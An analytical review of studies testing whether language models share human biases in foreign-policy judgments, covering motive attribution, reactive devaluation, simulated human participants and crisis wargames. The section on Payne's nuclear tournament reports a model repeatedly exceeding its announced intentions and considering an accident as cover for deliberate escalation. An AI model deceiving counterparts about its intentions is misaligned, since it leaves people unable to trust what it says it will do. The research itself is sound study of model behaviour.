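Someone who explains an act by the actor's character may see good character in it rather than hostility. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared the models' answers with those of two human samples, of 125 and 742 people. The table shows how much reporting the fraud raised or lowered two six-point ratings of the physician's motives, with the smaller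 sample as the human baseline.

| Who judged | Wish to help others | Hostile motives |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People rated the physician more favorably for reporting the fraud, but they also rated the physician's motives as more hostile. The models also gave more favorable ratings, but mostly without rating the motives as more hostile. Averaged over the whole experiment, the models rated hostile motives 1.07 points lower than people did and self-interest 0.91 points lower. In four of the five models, hostile motives also counted less against the physician's character than they did for people.

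If the human suspicion is a bias, these models are too trusting. But the physician is fictional, so nobody can say whose reading is right. A whistleblower is also a poor stand-in for an enemy, because people are quickest to assume bad motives in those they already dislike. A model that attributes good motives to a physician might not attribute them to a rival general.

Intentionality bias can also affect judgments of harm. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) argues that models should be more objective than people when judging whether a bad outcome was deliberate. An early comparison, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 roughly matched people's judgments of which harms were intended. Its ten scenarios involved only mild harm, so it could not test whether models infer more intent when the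 harm is more serious. The replication by Zhu and colleagues tested this with a story about a sunken ship and found that the models were cautious about inferring intent.

### Accidents in the nuclear tournament

Payne's tournament is the only one of these tests that required models to interpret a rival state's actions. Accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that such an escalation was unintended, and Payne reports that the rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote of its opponent's "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error.

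That label is too strong for the evidence. Payne supports it with quotations but doesn't count how often models considered an accident. One side's briefing also described the enemy leader as "erratic" and as having a dangerously high tolerance for risk, so the models' explanations based on the leader's character came partly from the prompt.

The rivals were also often right to suspect intent. Accidents affected at most 15% of nuclear-level actions, while Claude went beyond its announced intentions in 60% to 70% of its actions on the middle and upper parts of the scale. Accidents could therefore explain at most about a quarter of the cases in which it did so, and an uninvolved observer would usually have blamed Claude's intentions as well.

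The models' forecasts are better evidence because Payne could check them against what the rival did. On a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Gemini 3 Flash overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points. GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43, and Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right. Only Gemini erred in the hawkish direction. The results may differ partly because the three models did not all face the same opponents.

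Explaining an adversary's actions by its character can also lead to missing hostile intent. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", but Payne thinks Claude did it deliberately.

The models' private reasoning mostly suggests that when they stayed silent about their accidents, they understood that the rival didn't know what had happened. Claude noted that its opponent did not know an escalation had been accidental, and considered using the accident as cover for a deliberate escalation. One remark does resemble the illusion of transparency, the human tendency to overestimate how well others can read one's thoughts. Claude worried that an accident "may have revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate", although the rival had seen only a more violent act.

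Models can also describe the security dilemma and still escalate. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" between the two sides but then ordered multiple nuclear strikes, reasoning that rivals everywhere would take a retreat as proof that pressure worked.

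## Discounting an adversary's proposals

Reactive devaluation, one of the seven biases on the 2009 list, means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. An experimenter can test for it by changing only the name of a proposal's author.

### One peace plan under two names

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, ran this test on people with a stake in the outcome. In the first of three studies, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by the Israeli side less favourably when told it was Palestinian than when told it came from their own government.

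The second study used a Palestinian plan and added Israeli Arabs as readers. Jews rated the plan lower when they believed the Palestinian side had written it, and Arabs rated it lower when they believed the Israeli side had. The discount therefore depended on the reader, since a general distrust of Palestinian documents would have lowered both groups' ratings under the Palestinian byline.

Kahneman and Renshon report that pro-Israeli Americans saw a hypothetical proposal as favouring the Palestinians when they thought Palestinians had written it, but as "evenhanded" when they thought Israelis had. These Americans had no land to give up, so sympathy with one side seems to be enough to make people discount the other side's proposals.

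The same split can appear within one society. Maoz and colleagues also presented a proposal as coming from Israel's dovish government, then led by Yitzhak Rabin. Jewish hawks judged it much as they might have judged a foreign adversary's proposal, as relatively bad for Israel and good for the Palestinians, while Jewish doves did not. Israeli Arabs thought it relatively bad for the Palestinians and good for Israel.

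Reactive devaluation may not explain all of this. The hawks and the Arab readers disagreed about which side the proposal favoured, so at least one group misjudged the balance. But loss aversion would also make each group feel its own side's concessions more, whoever wrote the proposal. Hawks and doves also want different things from a peace plan, so they can disagree about the same text without either being wrong. The comparisons in which only the byline changed are better evidence of reactive devaluation, because the terms and the readers' values stayed the same.

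An adversary's reaction to a proposal can change how people rate it, even when their own side made it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession Israel had offered. Their opinion of the concession depended on whether the report said the other side had accepted or rejected it.

### When a discount is reasonable

Governments write proposals to serve their own interests, so who wrote a proposal is evidence about whom it serves. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, argues that people can reasonably assume that whatever helps an opponent hurts their own side. If they can't tell what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is a useful clue. Kahneman and Renshon likewise accept that leaders have a duty to be wary of attractive offers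 from untrustworthy sources, so only excessive wariness counts as a bias.

The readers in the first study who gave the plan a lower rating believed its false byline and may have drawn a sensible conclusion from it. The fact that the plan was really Israeli therefore doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

A proposal from the adversary also has an advantage, because a government will probably accept its own offer. Suppose a leader's own plan is worth 10 to the country but the adversary has only a 30% chance of accepting it, while the adversary's plan is worth 5 and the adversary is certain to accept it. If failed talks are worth nothing, pursuing the first plan is worth 3 on average and accepting the second is worth 5. Experimenters should therefore ask separately how good a plan is for the reader's side and whether the reader's government should accept it.

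### Separating inference from bias

Some invented numbers show how an experiment could tell a reasonable discount from a bias. Suppose every peace plan is either fair, and worth 10 to the reader's country, or slanted, and worth −10. In the past, 80% of the plans from the reader's own government have been fair, compared with 40% of the adversary's. A reader who knows only who wrote a plan should value it like this:

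own government's plan: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

adversary's plan: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

The evidence justifies a discount of 8. If readers actually give the two plans 6 and −5, their discount is 11, and the remaining 3 is bias:

bias = observed discount − justified discount

In a real conflict, nobody knows the figures of 80% and 40%, so a researcher who observes a discount of 11 can't tell how much of it is bias. The researcher can measure the bias by repeating the experiment with readers who see all the terms of a fair plan, including the maps, the dates and the penalties for breaking it. The plan is then clearly worth 10 under either name. The discount should fall from 8 to 0 among readers who were only making an inference, and from 11 to 3 among readers who also dislike the adversary's name.

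Reading the terms leaves some uncertainty if readers can misunderstand them. Suppose they classify nine plans in ten correctly, whether the plans are fair or slanted. By Bayes' rule, a plan that looks fair then has a 97% chance of being fair if their own government wrote it and an 86% chance if the adversary did. The plans are then worth about 9.5 and 7.1, so 2.3 of the remaining discount of 3 would reflect uncertainty rather than bias. The experiment therefore needs simple terms. It also needs a neutral party to enforce them, because an author's name is evidence about whether the author will keep a promise.

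Vague terms cause a similar problem. Readers may take "secure borders" to mean one thing from their own government and another from an adversary, and they may be right to do so. Maoz and colleagues examined how such differences in interpretation contribute to the discount in their third study. An experimenter can check for them by asking readers how much land the plan would transfer. If the answers differ between bylines, the byline has changed what readers think the plan means. If the answers match but the ratings differ, the byline has changed how much readers like the same terms.

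### Models rating the same text under different names

The largest test of how author labels affect language models used opinions instead of offers. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner from China, xAI's Grok 2 and the French model Mistral Large, all since replaced by newer models. Each model wrote 50 short statements of "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, including Taiwan's sovereignty, vaccination mandates and press freedom, for a total of 4,800 statements.

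All four models then rated their agreement with every statement, from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. In one condition the prompt named no author. In the others it described the author as a person, a person from the United States, France or China, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name. The total was 192,000 ratings:

4,800 statements × 10 conditions × 4 models = 192,000

When no author was given, the four models nearly always agreed with one another's statements, with averages generally above 90 on a 100-point scale. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. DeepSeek's average fell the most, by 6.2 points. Agreement fell much further on the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza).

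| Model | Developer's country | Change in agreement on international politics when the author was "a person from China" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | China | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | United States | −14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | France | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | United States | −2.6 points |

These three topics make up an eighth of the statements but account for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall. Some individual scores changed far more than the average. DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85 points when "a person" had written it and 0 when the person was from China. A large average drop can come from extreme changes to a minority of texts rather than a small discount on every text. If a quarter of the statements fell from 90 to 0 and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by 22.5 points. Occasional total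 reversals may be worse than a small, steady discount for someone relying on a model to assess diplomatic papers.

These shifts are errors by the standard of the peace-plan example. The models had the whole text, and an opinion contains no promise that its author might break. The models were asked only whether they agreed, and the author's nationality shouldn't affect the answer.

### A different fault from the human one

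People discount a proposal because it comes from the other side. The prompt gave these models no country or interest to defend, so they had no opposing side. If they had sided with their developers' countries, DeepSeek should have been the most favorable to Chinese authors, but it was the least favorable.

The models didn't favour themselves either. Three of the four agreed slightly less with statements when the prompt named the model itself as the author than when it named nobody. The exception was o3-mini. There were also exceptions by topic. For statements on the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's average agreement score was 98.3 when the prompt named Mistral as the author and about 95 when it named another model.

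A fixed prejudice against Chinese authors fits better, but it doesn't explain the variation between topics. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about one point more when the author was Chinese and one to two points less when the author was American. Germani and Spitale found no visible discount on Chinese authors for environmental topics. On healthcare, the models discounted American authors instead, especially Grok 2. Grok gave a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95 points when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", with the explanation that the statement didn't match the American system.

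Germani and Spitale attribute this to models expecting people to share their government's position and judging the text from that point of view. DeepSeek's stated reasons support this explanation. It rejected the statement on Taiwan on the grounds that a Chinese person should accept the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. It also cut its rating of a pro-Ukrainian statement from 95 to 15 under a Chinese byline, citing China's official neutrality. A model's stated reasons may not be the cause of its answer, but here they match the pattern across topics.

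If that explanation is right, the models' error is almost the opposite of reactive devaluation. People distrust an adversary's proposal because they think it serves the adversary, but the models marked down Chinese authors for disagreeing with Beijing. An ordinary reader might trust such a statement more, because its author gains nothing by it and may be taking a risk.

The models in this experiment had written the statements as their own positions and mostly agreed with them already, so a label could lower a rating far more than raise it. A better test would add statements defending Beijing's position and attribute them to Chinese, American and unnamed authors. A fixed prejudice would lower the ratings of these statements under the Chinese label too, whereas an expectation that authors follow their governments should raise them.

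A sincere concession is often out of character, so a model that rates texts lower when they don't sound like their author could judge a hostile government's conciliatory offer more harshly than its usual demands. This would obstruct a settlement just as reactive devaluation does, but nobody has shown that the effect found with opinions also occurs with offers.

### Leanings for and against particular countries

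Other research measures models' attitudes toward particular states without changing the author of a text. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used 722 records from the United Nations Security Council to test GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3. Across five tests, the models tended to place China and Russia closer to the opposing side than the paper's baselines did, and the United States, Britain and France closer to the supporting side.

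One of the tests told a model that a resolution had failed because of a veto and asked which of the five permanent members had cast it, although the Council had adopted all of these resolutions. The models blamed Russia far more than the others. Choi and colleagues count this as a bias against Russia, but it could be a sound inference from history, since Moscow has cast more vetoes than any other permanent member. It is also hard to tell bias from sound inference when a model judges a peace plan, because the author's record is relevant evidence.

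Choi and colleagues' voting test has a firmer standard, because it compares the models' votes with real ones. A model votes as the representative of one of the five countries on 66 draft resolutions that the Council did not adopt. A model playing Britain scores +1 for supporting a draft that Britain voted against and +0.5 for supporting one on which Britain abstained. Errors in the other direction count as negative. Models playing the Western members supported the drafts more than those countries really had. A model's image of a country therefore partly persists when it speaks for that country, and a model told to take a country's side may represent it inaccurately.

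### Swapping the model's side

To tell a human-like discount from a fixed one, researchers need to change the model's side as well as the author. Suppose a model advises state A in half the runs and state B in the other half, and rates how good one plan is for the state it advises. The plan carries A's name in some runs and B's name in others. These invented ratings show three possible results:

| Pattern | A's adviser: plan from A / from B | B's adviser: plan from A / from B |
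|---|---|---|
| Discounts whichever state is the adversary | 70 / 50 | 50 / 70 |
| Always discounts B | 70 / 50 | 70 / 50 |
| Does some of both | 70 / 45 | 60 / 65 |

For each adviser, subtract the rating under B's name from the rating under A's name, and call the results D_A and D_B. Then:

discount on the adversary = (D_A − D_B) / 2

fixed discount on B = (D_A + D_B) / 2

In the last row, D_A is 25 and D_B is −5, so the discount on the adversary is 15 and the fixed discount on B is 10. Each subtraction compares two ratings by the same adviser, so the result isn't distorted if the plan is better for one state than for the other.

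A's adviser gives identical ratings in the first two rows. An experiment that always puts the model on the American side and makes China the adversary would therefore measure a discount of 20 in both cases and couldn't identify the cause. Germani and Spitale's experiment has the opposite limitation, since it varied the author but didn't assign the model a side. The trade-proposal experiment that Zhu and colleagues reran on models is closer to the human studies because it concerns an actual offer.

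The test should use both real and invented countries. A discount that comes from a nation's reputation would disappear when the states have made-up names, while a discount on adversaries in general would remain. Some runs should give only a summary of the plan and others the full terms with a neutral enforcer, to separate bias from inferences about unstated terms or compliance. Other runs should compare a conciliatory plan with a hard-line one, to check whether the model is reacting to offers that seem out of character.

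The instructions also need careful wording. A model told to play a loyal adviser may criticise the adversary's plan because criticism fits the role. The researchers could instead tell the model only that the user works for A's foreign ministry, which is closer to how a government would use it.

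## The same three experiments run on people and on language models

Most of the model tests described so far had no human group answering the same questions. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o through the three experiments on hawkish biases that Kertzer and colleagues had run on nearly 4,000 people, using the same scenarios and varying the same details.

### The three tasks

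In the epidemic task, people choose between two policies for an outbreak that threatens 600 lives. In the gain frame, Policy A saves 200 people for certain, while Policy B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The loss frame describes the same policies by the number of deaths, so 400 people die for certain under Policy A. Both policies save 200 people on average in either frame, but prospect theory predicts that more people will gamble in the loss frame. The task has no adversary, so it is relevant to war only if a losing government gambles for the same reason as people in the loss frame.

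In the sinking task, a ship has sunk and people judge how likely it is that an adversary acted with hostile intent. The scenario varies whether anyone died, to test intentionality bias, the tendency to see more intent behind graver harm. In Harvard's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?*, Kertzer gives an everyday example. We ignore a stranger who brushes past us but suspect an attack if the same stranger slams into us.

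Deaths are weak evidence about the cause of a sinking, because an accident can drown a crew too. If attacks usually kill more people than accidents do, it is reasonable to suspect an attack slightly more when people die, but the experiment can't show how much more.

The trade task tests reactive devaluation by attributing the same proposed deal between the United States and China to different authors. The deal would cut both countries' tariffs, protect intellectual property, adjust currency policy and create a United Nations watchdog.

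In the human study, 760 people decided alone. Another 1,658 worked in 406 groups of equals, and 1,555 worked in 365 groups where a leader decided after hearing advice. The groups talked in online chatrooms and averaged about four members.

Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as susceptible to the biases as individuals, and that neither kind of group significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to disagree. Kertzer told Harvard that the tendency to take risks when losing may even grow when people decide together.

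The experiments could have missed a small difference between groups and individuals, so the lack of a significant reduction doesn't prove that they were equally biased. There may also have been little bias to reduce in the trade task, since Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the human data found that the author's name had no statistically significant effect on people who decided alone.

### How the replication worked

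Zhu and colleagues replaced each person with a simulated participant, a language model answering in their place. Their main version used a persona prompt, which describes a person for the model to play. They built these descriptions from the 2022 participants' survey answers on topics such as age, party, religion, personality, attitude to risk and work experience. The prompt presented the answers as an interview transcript and included a short account of the person's worldview and how they made decisions. The researchers addressed GPT-4o as "an expert role-player" and told it to predict what this person would say next.

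For the individual experiments, the model read the persona and the scenario and answered directly. The group experiments took more steps:

1. The software created one GPT-4o agent for each member of a real group from 2022, with the same role and the same version of the scenario.
2. In each round, every agent read the same chat history and either posted a message or passed. New messages appeared only in the next round, so the agents in a round could not react to one another.
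3. A coordinating program ended the discussion when the agents reached agreement or signalled that they had finished.
4. Each agent then privately gave a final answer and a reason for it.
5. The median answer counted as the decision of a group of equals. In the other groups, the leader's answer counted.

The software drew the personas independently of the group lists, so each simulated group matched its human counterpart in size, roles and scenario, but its personas were not modeled on that group's members. The researchers estimate that all three experiments on all 771 groups cost about $980.

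Zhu and colleagues calculated each treatment effect separately for people and for models, then compared the two. Under their looser standard, the effects matched if they had the same direction. Under their stricter standard, they matched if both were classified the same way, as positive, negative or not significant.

### People and models deciding alone

When given personas, GPT-4o matched the human classification on all three tasks. One match was a null result, because the author of the trade proposal had no significant effect on either people or the model.

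| Task | People | GPT-4o with a persona | GPT-4o without a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Significant: more gambling in the loss frame | Significant, same direction | Significant, same direction |
| Sinking | Significant: more hostile intent seen when people died | Significant, same direction | Significant, same direction |
| Trade proposal | Not significant | Not significant | Significant |

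The perfect score partly reflects the choice of prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried four prompts and chose the main one partly because it matched these same human results. Leaving out the narrative summary reduced the matches from three to one. Replacing it with an instruction to reason step by step gave two matches, as did using no persona. A fair test would use one set of experiments to choose the prompt and another to score it.

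Giving the models personas brought the spread of their answers closer to the human spread in the epidemic and sinking tasks. The gap between the two spreads fell from 0.274 to 0.037 for the epidemic and from 0.086 to 0.020 for the sinking. It hardly changed in the trade task.

But the model's answers can be as spread out as the human ones and still differ from them. Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the human distribution. Giving GPT-4o personas brought its answers closer to the human ones for the epidemic, reducing the distance from 0.256 to 0.102, but moved them further away for the sinking (from 0.078 to 0.178) and the trade proposal (from 0.249 to 0.291).

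The personas also failed to show which people are most prone to a bias. Zhu and colleagues ran 108 tests of whether a personal characteristic, such as ideology or attitude to risk, changed the size of a treatment effect. The human and model results agreed in 91 tests (84%), but in all of these neither result was significant. Six differences were significant only in people, and eleven only in the model.

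Only 6 of the 108 human results were significant, so a rule that always predicted "no difference" would have been right 94% of the time, more often than the model was. These simulations therefore can't reliably show whether, say, older or more conservative advisers are more easily swayed by a loss frame.

GPT-4o's answers were also little help in estimating the size of the human effects. Zhu and colleagues estimated the effects from a quarter of the human results, first alone and then with the model's answers added. They gave those answers the weight that the data justified, typically about 12% of full weight. Adding them reduced the average error only from 0.086 to 0.085.

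The model did not reliably correct lopsided samples, such as those with too many conservatives. In 120,000 simulated draws from such samples, its correction was in the right direction 53.9% of the time, little better than a coin toss. It brought the estimate closer to the full human result in 40.7% of the draws and made the average error larger.

### Groups of people and groups of models

In groups, the human and model effects pointed the same way in five of six comparisons, and four had the same classification. The table's last column gives the p-value for the difference in size between the human and model effects. A low value means a gap this large would be unlikely if the two effects were really equal.

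| Task | Who decides | Same direction? | Same classification? | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Group of equals | Yes | Yes | p > .05 |
| Epidemic | Leader | Yes | Yes | p = .002 |
| Sinking | Group of equals | Yes | No: significant only in people | p = .005 |
| Sinking | Leader | Yes | Yes | p > .05 |
| Trade proposal | Group of equals | Yes | Yes | p = .040 |
| Trade proposal | Leader | No | No: significant only in models | p = .089 |

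The results for people and models matched most clearly on the epidemic task, where the loss frame increased gambling in both, whether they decided alone, as equals or under a leader. Under a leader, however, the size of the effect differed significantly between people and models. It also differed significantly for the trade proposal in groups of equals, so effect sizes differed in two of the four cases where people and models received the same classification.

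Testing six differences at once makes a false positive more likely. A strict correction would require a p-value below about .008. The difference with a p-value of .040 would not meet that threshold, but the other two significant differences would.

Five matches in direction out of six is also modest evidence. If the model's effects had pointed up or down at random, at least five of the six would still have matched about 11% of the time:

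(6 + 1) / 2^6 = 7/64 ≈ 0.11

Zhu and colleagues recommend using the simulations to decide which treatments are worth testing on human groups. The results support this use better than they support the idea that models share human biases to the same degree, because a researcher screening treatments can tolerate some wrong predictions.

The comparisons also can't show whether discussion makes models more or less biased, because the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference between a model's effect alone and its effect in a group. A significant effect in one setting and a non-significant one in another may differ only by chance.

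### Why the deaths mattered less to groups of models

The most informative mismatch was in the sinking task, where deaths significantly raised suspicion in human groups of equals but not in simulated ones. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts of the simulated discussions and found that the agents kept returning to the scenario's phrase "without further information," which they treated as a warning against guessing.

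In one group, everyone on the ship had died. All five advisers began by stressing how little they knew and raised mechanical failure and accident as possible causes. They called the deaths tragic but gave them little weight as evidence. Over the next rounds they discussed gathering intelligence, working with allies and avoiding escalation. In the end, most rated hostile intent "somewhat unlikely" or "unlikely", and one declined to give a probability.

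An uninvolved observer might well prefer this judgment to the human one, since the number of deaths is weak evidence of the cause. But the agents' caution could be a fault in a crisis where a government has to respond within the hour, because an adviser that responds to every ambiguous attack by asking for more information would be of little use.

The wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was given the same scenario when it answered alone, and there the deaths significantly raised its suspicion. Unless the difference is due to chance, something about the group format must have strengthened the caution. The agents may have persuaded one another, as each new message repeated the call for evidence. They also had to give a reason with their final answer, while the model alone answered directly, and having to give a reason may itself have favoured caution. Researchers could separate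 these explanations by removing the phrase from some runs and asking for reasons in the individual version.

In the trade discussions, as in the human research, it is hard to tell a bias from a sensible inference. In one transcript, a leader and several advisers discussed a proposal written by China. The advisers objected to China's record on intellectual property and its currency, and they doubted that a United Nations watchdog could restrain a powerful country. These objections concern whether China would keep the deal, so it is relevant that China wrote the proposal. The group then added staged concessions, American-led oversight and automatic penalties. The leader was more favourable to the proposal than any of the advisers, both at the start and at the end.

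Across the groups with leaders, the author's name had a significant negative effect on the models' decisions. "Negative" seems to mean less support for China's version, because Zhu and colleagues also write that reactive devaluation was larger among the models than among people in groups. If so, the leader described above was not typical.

### Disagreement inside the groups

Zhu and colleagues also compared how much group members differed in their final answers. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the variance within each group. A unanimous group has a variance of 0, and a group of five that splits four to one between two policies has a variance of 0.2.

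| Task | Who decides | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Group of equals | 0.130 | 0.203 |
| Epidemic | Leader | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Sinking | Group of equals | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Sinking | Leader | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Trade proposal | Group of equals | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Trade proposal | Leader | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The models disagreed more than people did about the epidemic and less about the sinking and the trade proposal. The personas probably explain some of the disagreement about the epidemic, because the choice depends on attitude to risk, which the personas specify. In one group that read the gain frame, four advisers preferred the certain option and one preferred the gamble. One of the four cited a "conservative and conscientious nature", while the fifth based its argument on a persona described as comfortable with risk. After seven rounds, all five privately gave the answer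 they had started with.

A survey profile contains no equally direct guide to how a ship sank, so the agents had less to distinguish them and may have all defaulted to the same cautious interpretation. A government that used several copies of one model as advisers could therefore mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The figures for groups of equals are not quite comparable between people and models, because people who thought their group was unanimous reported the group's answer, while every simulated member gave its own. The groups with leaders don't have this problem and show the same pattern.

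The analysis excluded any simulated group in which even one agent gave an ambiguous answer, used the wrong scale or gave no answer. This left 879 of 1,619 eligible pairs of human and simulated group results. For the sinking, it left 133 of 495. If agents refused most often when they were unsure about the adversary's intent, the remaining groups may be unusually willing to judge that intent.

### Predicting a bias and having one

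With the persona prompt, GPT-4o predicts what a particular person would say. A psychologist who knew about framing effects could fill in the epidemic questionnaire for 760 strangers and reproduce the human result without being prone to the error. Likewise, a model's correct prediction shows that it has learned about human bias, but not what it would recommend when asked for its own advice.

Models are often good at such predictions. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. According to *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), the predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but systematically overestimated their size. Zhu and colleagues' main results fit this pattern, in which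 models often predict the direction of an effect correctly but not its size.

The same caution applies to studies that tell a model to act like a human. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models given this instruction reproduced human biases accurately. The paper notes that they might only be matching patterns from training, since these choice problems are common in existing datasets. A more complex conversation beforehand did not affect people's attachment to the status quo, but the models failed to match this pattern in most cases. A model imitating people can therefore reproduce a well-known bias and still be wrong about which conditions change it.

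Without a persona, GPT-4o reads the original task and chooses, which comes closer to testing its own disposition. It gambled more in the loss frame and inferred more hostile intent when people had died. These two results are better evidence that GPT-4o has human-like biases than any of its answers while playing a described person.

In the trade task, GPT-4o without a persona showed a significant effect where people deciding alone did not. Zhu and colleagues call this effect positive but don't state which direction counts as positive. In the other two tasks, positive means the biased direction, so GPT-4o most likely rated the proposal lower when the adversary had written it. If so, GPT-4o showed a hawkish bias that the human experiment did not establish in individuals, and the persona prompt hid it. But Zhu and colleagues don't report testing whether the effects with and without a persona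 differed significantly.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises replications in which models often showed larger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original studies had found none. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychological experiments. The models reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. GPT-4o's personas also failed to reproduce interactions.

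Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a related bias without personas. In each of their 80 stories, someone knowingly causes a side effect without caring about it, and the model rates how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10. The side effect is harmful in half the stories and beneficial in the other half. People tend to rate the harmful side effects as more intentional, and so did the fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. But these stories compare harm with benefit, while the sinking task compares greater harm with less, so they support only the general point that models can rate bad outcomes as more intentional.

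A language model given no persona in the prompt still answers in a role its developers trained, the default "Assistant" persona that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes. A survey written for people may also lead the model to answer as a typical respondent. Even if the model's choices closely matched people's, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) argues that matching choices do not show that the same mechanism produced them.

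Researchers could test separately whether a model can predict a human bias and whether it has that bias, by giving it the same scenario under two instructions, to make the decision itself and to predict what most people would decide. Suppose the loss frame raises gambling by 25 percentage points among people (an invented figure). A model that predicts this shift but doesn't show it in its own decisions would be a useful simulator of human leaders and, on this bias at least, a safe adviser. A model that shifts by 25 points itself but predicts no change in people would be unsuitable for either role.

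Most of this evidence concerns GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Zhu and colleagues chose it partly because it had been among the more restrained models in earlier foreign policy tests, so they thought it would be a conservative test for hawkish judgment. But a restrained model can still react strongly to a loss frame.

The researchers also gave the original tasks, without personas, to 14 leading models from American and Chinese laboratories. This part of the paper comes closest to showing what current models would decide for themselves, but the results appear mainly in an appendix figure, with little discussion of individual models. The paper warns that this test can't show whether differences between the models come from their training.

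## How models and people differ in whole crisis games

In the three experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, each participant made one decision, which had no consequences. In a crisis game, players make several decisions as the situation changes. This is closer to what a government faces, but the results are harder to interpret because choices depend on the rules of the game as well as the players' judgment. Few crisis games with language models have also included human players.

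### Experts and models in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made the first detailed comparison. They split 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, involving a US aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

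The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended when the ships could fire and how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the militia. This happened whatever a team had recommended, so no team had to deal with the results of its own advice. In the second move, they planned a response. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate.

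GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old, received the same briefings. For each game, a single model wrote a discussion among six players described to it, then gave the team's decision.

For 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose the action. The count fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could miss modest differences, so these counts may overstate the similarity. The models were closer to the experts in how they responded to the experimental treatments. China's stance affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while the weapon's accuracy affected none of them. Crew training affected only GPT-3.5's choices.

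The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices but not in others. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting. In the second move, all three favoured a surge in defence production, and GPT-4o also favoured clandestine and special operations. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at the Chinese boats. Payne later cited the study as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues wrote only that they can be.

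The format affected choices as much as the model did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more aggressive choices, closer to the experts', when they wrote out a discussion before deciding, which implies that they were less aggressive than the experts without one. GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive than the experts when its discussions were longer.

Models and people also acted differently after a restrained first move. The table shows how often a team acted aggressively in the second move, depending on its first.

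| Who played | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

When experts began by de-escalating, they avoided aggressive action in about a third of cases. GPT-4o avoided it in only one in seven, while GPT-4's rate was within the margin of error of the experts' rate.

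GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often when the briefing included the president's three priorities than when it didn't, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have followed the order of the list, which put the lives of service members first.

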